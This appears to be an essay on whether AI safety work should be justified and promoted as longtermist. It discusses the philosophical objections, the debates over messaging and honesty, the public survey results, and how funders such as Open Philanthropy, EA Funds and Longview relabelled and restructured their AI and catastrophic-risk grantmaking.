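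Classifying by motive is harder than these examples suggest. Vaintrob allows that a project may also count as longtermist if it at least looks good from a longtermist point of view. Gascon's research could then be longtermist whatever he thinks about it. If only motive counts, the same experiment can be longtermist when one researcher runs it but not when a colleague with a different motive does. It is also unclear whose motive matters if the researcher wants to protect her own children and the foundation paying her cares about the year 30,000. In a footnote, Vaintrob mentions classifying projects by where their impact lies, but she thinks this would be more difficult. That approach is close to Thorstad's comparison of long-term and short-term value.

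She believes the two meanings are diverging. As AI risk came to seem more urgent, people joined the field for reasons unrelated to the distant future, but others kept calling it longtermist. She generally tries to reserve the word for projects with a longtermist motive, and suggests that anyone who uses it say which meaning they intend.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and used to run its longtermist grantmaking, had complicated motives for working on AI. In an interview that Vaintrob quotes, he said the world underrates "philosophical longtermism", the view that the sheer number of future people settles how to do the most good. But he gave this view only a minority of the seats in his "moral parliament", the mix of ethical theories he takes seriously. He worked on AI because he thought the risks were imminent and real enough to make it competitive with other causes, and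 perhaps the best of them, even on "much less aggressive valuations of the future".

A less aggressive valuation can still be substantial, so Karnofsky could be a longtermist in MacAskill's weaker sense while rejecting the strong version. His account supports Alexander's claim that people can put AI first without strong longtermism, but it doesn't show that he would put AI first if he cared only about people alive today.

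### The same act with a different justification

Motives are facts about people, whereas longtermism is a claim about what makes an act worth doing. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, points out that longtermism implies that a project's far-future value justifies it, even when the project also helps people in need now. Gascon and a longtermist colleague could agree about every experiment and still disagree about why the experiments are worth funding.

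The justification matters when someone objects to it. Curran's own objection concerns aggregation, the practice of adding up small benefits to many people until they outweigh a large benefit to one. Suppose a man lies unconscious on a railway track, and stopping the train would make its passengers late. Most of us think we should stop it however many passengers there are. Curran argues that longtermist projects have a similar problem, because they typically improve each future person's prospects only very slightly.

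In one of Curran's examples, a philanthropist can pay either for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or for AI security research that protects a country of 100 million people. The research halves a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal catastrophe, which saves 50 people in expectation. Someone who adds up benefits will choose the research, but someone who compares people one at a time will choose the patients, because each patient would otherwise die and the research raises each citizen's chance of survival by only one in two million.

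These citizens are alive today, so replacing the longtermist justification with a near-term one doesn't answer the objection. The $1 billion programme in the earlier examples lowers each living person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, which still gives each of them only a weak claim compared with a dying patient's. Their claims would be much stronger if the research lowered everyone's risk by several percentage points. Other objections do depend on the justification. A person-affecting view gives someone a reason to reject most of the programme's long-term value, but not to doubt that it would save people who already exist.

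### Promoting goals or means

Advocates for AI safety have to decide which justification to give first. Alexander recommended starting with the danger AI poses to the listener. In his reply to *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, MacAskill said he was nervous about any plan that didn't promote what its supporters fundamentally care about. He wanted them to promote goals instead of means, so that people would change what they do when the facts change. He cited the 1970s campaign against nuclear power as a warning. Because it promoted opposition to a particular technology instead of the goal behind that opposition, environmentalists learned to hate what he considers one of the best clean technologies.

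For a longtermist, reducing AI risk is a means to a better long-term future. MacAskill therefore worried that people recruited through fear for themselves might leave if advanced AI came to seem further away, or might favour speeding AI up if they thought the risk was small, a view he said was already common in Silicon Valley. He added that people who want only to avoid extinction might overlook the possibility that humanity solves the alignment problem and then uses AI to lock in bad values. He thought a large part of the future's expected value could be lost this way.

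Timelines have mostly shortened since he wrote, so nobody has yet seen whether near-term recruits would leave. Longtermist recruits could leave too, if somebody like Thorstad persuaded them that the future is worth less than they had thought. MacAskill partly anticipated this by advising people to promote whichever ideas they are least likely to give up in the next ten years. For him that was the weaker form of longtermism, but he accepted that others might feel surer that transformative AI is a very big deal and that the world isn't thinking about it enough. He recommended promoting both ideas and seeing which caught on.

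### Honesty about reasons

Lifland raised a different concern in his exchange with Alexander. His rough estimates had left it unclear whether work on AI risk beats other causes on near-term grounds, so telling people that it does seemed somewhat dishonest to him. This worried him most when the aim was to recruit people to work on the risk, because he wanted them to have coherent reasons for doing so. He was less sure that it mattered with donors, and even less sure with policymakers. He thought advocates would be more honest if they admitted that they care so much partly because they consider extinction worse than the deaths alone.

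*Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (2023) generalizes this worry, saying that it is probably wrong to persuade people to do something for one reason when you want them to do it for another and aren't open about that. A commenter replied that the older message had been more dishonest, because telling people that AI might kill everyone they know is misleading if you would take little interest in a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone but left enough survivors to rebuild.

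An advocate who believes that AI could kill the listener can honestly say so. But it is dishonest for the advocate to imply that this danger is enough to put AI ahead of malaria or factory farming without believing that too. Someone trying to persuade a government to regulate AI rarely needs to make this comparison, but someone asking a donor to move money from a malaria charity does.

### Should longtermism come first?

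Claire Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded efforts to bring people into longtermist work. In *EA and Longtermism* (2023), she also questioned the honesty of the usual approach, which introduces people to effective altruism as a general way of doing good. She felt uneasy about this when the organizers were fairly confident that those people would end up working on existential risk.

Her main argument was that the work no longer needs effective altruism or longtermism. Many of her colleagues had first become interested in doing good with careful reasoning, then in the far future, and only then in AI. She guessed that if they all lost their memories and somebody told them about the danger from AI, few would choose to recruit help by starting with abstract philosophy. Most would try to convince people that the danger was large and close. That approach might attract people who find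 the philosophy too utilitarian or don't enjoy it. She also noted that people with no interest in effective altruism produce much of the value in global health and farm animal welfare.

Zabel thought this case would have been much weaker ten years earlier, when AI was less capable and fewer credible people were worried about it. She wanted a medium-sized shift of effort for a few years, without giving up the older approach or the word "longtermism". She also admitted that the evidence from recruitment counted against her case. When she wrote the first draft in 2022, she knew of relatively few people who had come to work full-time on AI or biological risks because of the danger alone, though this seemed less true by 2023. But organizers had spent most of the previous decade introducing people to effective altruism first, so it isn't surprising that most recruits had come through it.

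One commenter imagined that effective altruists had settled on their best message in the early 2010s. They might have told people to earn money and give it to extremely effective charities, without explaining the principles behind that advice, and the movement might then have taken much longer to notice AI. Another commenter argued that people who look for the most valuable thing to do will take existential risk seriously for as long as it deserves it, but people who start with existential risk may never ask whether something else has become more important.

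Zabel gives an example of when a recruit's motive could matter. If the welfare of digital minds turned out to matter more than preventing misaligned AI, and the two goals conflicted, a recruit who cared only about surviving would be less helpful to people with Zabel's values. She considered this a real drawback, but not one that outweighed the benefit of reaching more people.

### How the public reacts

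MacAskill doubted that anyone could tell which message would work without testing it. He cited earlier tests by Rethink Priorities in which longtermism and existential risk did about equally well with the educated public. In those tests, AI ranked last among about ten dangers that people thought the government should prepare for. Two of the three most popular messages he listed were about threats to humanity or to the listener's children and grandchildren, so they were not really tests of longtermism alone.

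Rethink Priorities compared the labels more directly in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024). In one study, about 2,100 American adults each saw either terms such as "longtermism" and "global catastrophic risk reduction", descriptions of them, or both. Longtermism did poorly in all three groups, and people chose it as their least favourite more often than any other item. Global catastrophic risk reduction was fairly popular in all three.

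In another study, about 1,200 British adults rated specific causes alongside broader ideas. They liked AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction best, and longtermism least by a wide margin. The researchers estimated that about 70% of people would choose "effective giving", the next least popular item, over longtermism. AI safety was also among the topics people most wanted to learn about.

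These results support Alexander and Zabel on the narrow question of which words to use first. The wording may explain some of the gap, since the American participants read that longtermism concerns effects "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while the description of catastrophic risk listed pandemics, nuclear war and other familiar dangers. The researchers called the studies pilots and warned against relying on them too heavily. They had set up prediction markets on six of the comparisons, and the forecasters got four wrong, which supports MacAskill's doubts about armchair reasoning. But liking an idea in a survey is very different from spending a career on it, and none of the studies tested MacAskill's main fear, that people who join for near-term reasons will later leave.

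### How funders sort AI work

The label can determine which other projects a funder compares an AI grant with. In 2021 Open Philanthropy divided its work between two chief executives. Karnofsky kept AI and biosecurity, which the organization called longtermist, and Alexander Berger took global health, farm animal welfare and several other areas. Staff tended to judge longtermist grants by how much they raised the chance of a very long-lasting, good future, and Berger's grants by how much they improved health or well-being. The organization stopped calling Berger's half "near-termist", partly because the word wrongly suggested that the people doing this work didn't value future generations.

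Under this arrangement, an AI grant mainly had to compare well with other longtermist grants, and didn't have to save living people more cheaply than mosquito nets. Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (January 2023) reports that Karnofsky's side assumed in its budget planning that longtermist work would eventually get 30–50% of all available money.

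The name changed soon afterwards. Berger (2023) still used the name "Longtermism portfolio" in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, published in May 2023. By March 2024, Berger's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* listed AI and biosecurity under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Other organizations made similar changes, and Barnes guessed that their motive was almost entirely public relations. Zabel denied this in the comments. She said she had drafted her argument in summer 2022 and that shorter timelines had since made her favour the new term more. A technical AI safety researcher who isn't a longtermist added that the broader name described people already in the field.

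Barnes's better objection was that the new category leaves things out. It doesn't distinguish a disaster that kills 99% of people from one that kills everyone, although Parfit thought this difference was enormous. It also has no obvious place for longtermist projects that don't prevent catastrophes, such as patient philanthropy or improving the future if humanity survives.

Changing the name didn't settle how much money each half should get. Berger's 2024 review gives two reasons why the organization leaned towards catastrophic risks, neither of which depends on a new view about future generations. First, its assets had fallen, so it roughly doubled the standard for health and well-being grants, to about one year of healthy life for every $50. Second, the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, another large funder of work on catastrophic risks, had left good projects in that area without money.

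When the organization became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can support. It divided the capacity-building programme, which Zabel's team had become, between the Navigating Transformative AI fund and a fund for global catastrophic risks, but said that the team and its work stayed the same. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) justified philanthropy for AI safety without mentioning longtermism. It argued that competition rewards companies for making AI more capable, while the risks fall mostly on other people. This argument is just as strong for someone who cares only about the next twenty years.

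Coefficient still judges grants in separate ways. It tries to compare its health and well-being grants on a common scale, but for dangers such as bioterrorism it finds formal calculations for each grant less useful and relies more on judgement and ranking. It has also increased its health funding, raising its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, according to EA Funds, which runs several charitable funds. It described the increase as a one-off surge, made because it expects more money for such programmes in future.

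Smaller funds changed more in 2026. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announced the end of the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. The managers' reasons were practical. They had other work they wanted to do, and thought a new team should earn its own reputation. They still felt bound by what donors had given the money for. They set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to start a new Transformative AI Fund.

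The old fund could support anything longtermist, though in recent years it had mostly supported work on AI risk. The new one chooses projects by subject. It accepts proposals on digital minds and on making the future flourish, but expects them to be a small minority, and for now it supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where they involve AI. A refuge against natural pandemics would therefore fall outside its scope, however much it might benefit the distant future, while a project to prevent AI disasters in the next five years would fit easily. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page advises people to give elsewhere if they doubt that AI will be especially transformative or dangerous, but doesn't require any particular view on future generations.

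Longview Philanthropy's fund for the general public moved away from the word "longtermism". Townsend, Sim and Kit (2022) said in *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* that it would reduce existential and catastrophic risks and promote longtermist ideas. Longview later renamed it the Emerging Challenges Fund, and Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page describes its subject as "global security risks from emerging technologies". In 2026 Longview announced that it was closing the fund to concentrate on advising major donors.

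Giving What We Can, which recommends funds to donors, had relied on both of the closing funds for its own Risks and Resilience Fund. It sorts by cause so that people who want to protect future generations and people who fear a disaster in the next few decades can support the same work. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the organization reports that it approached eight possible replacements in 2026 and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. It plans to evaluate others, including the Transformative AI Fund, in early 2027. Until then it will hold back at least part of what donors have given since October, because nuclear policy alone wouldn't suit the range of worldviews it wants to serve.
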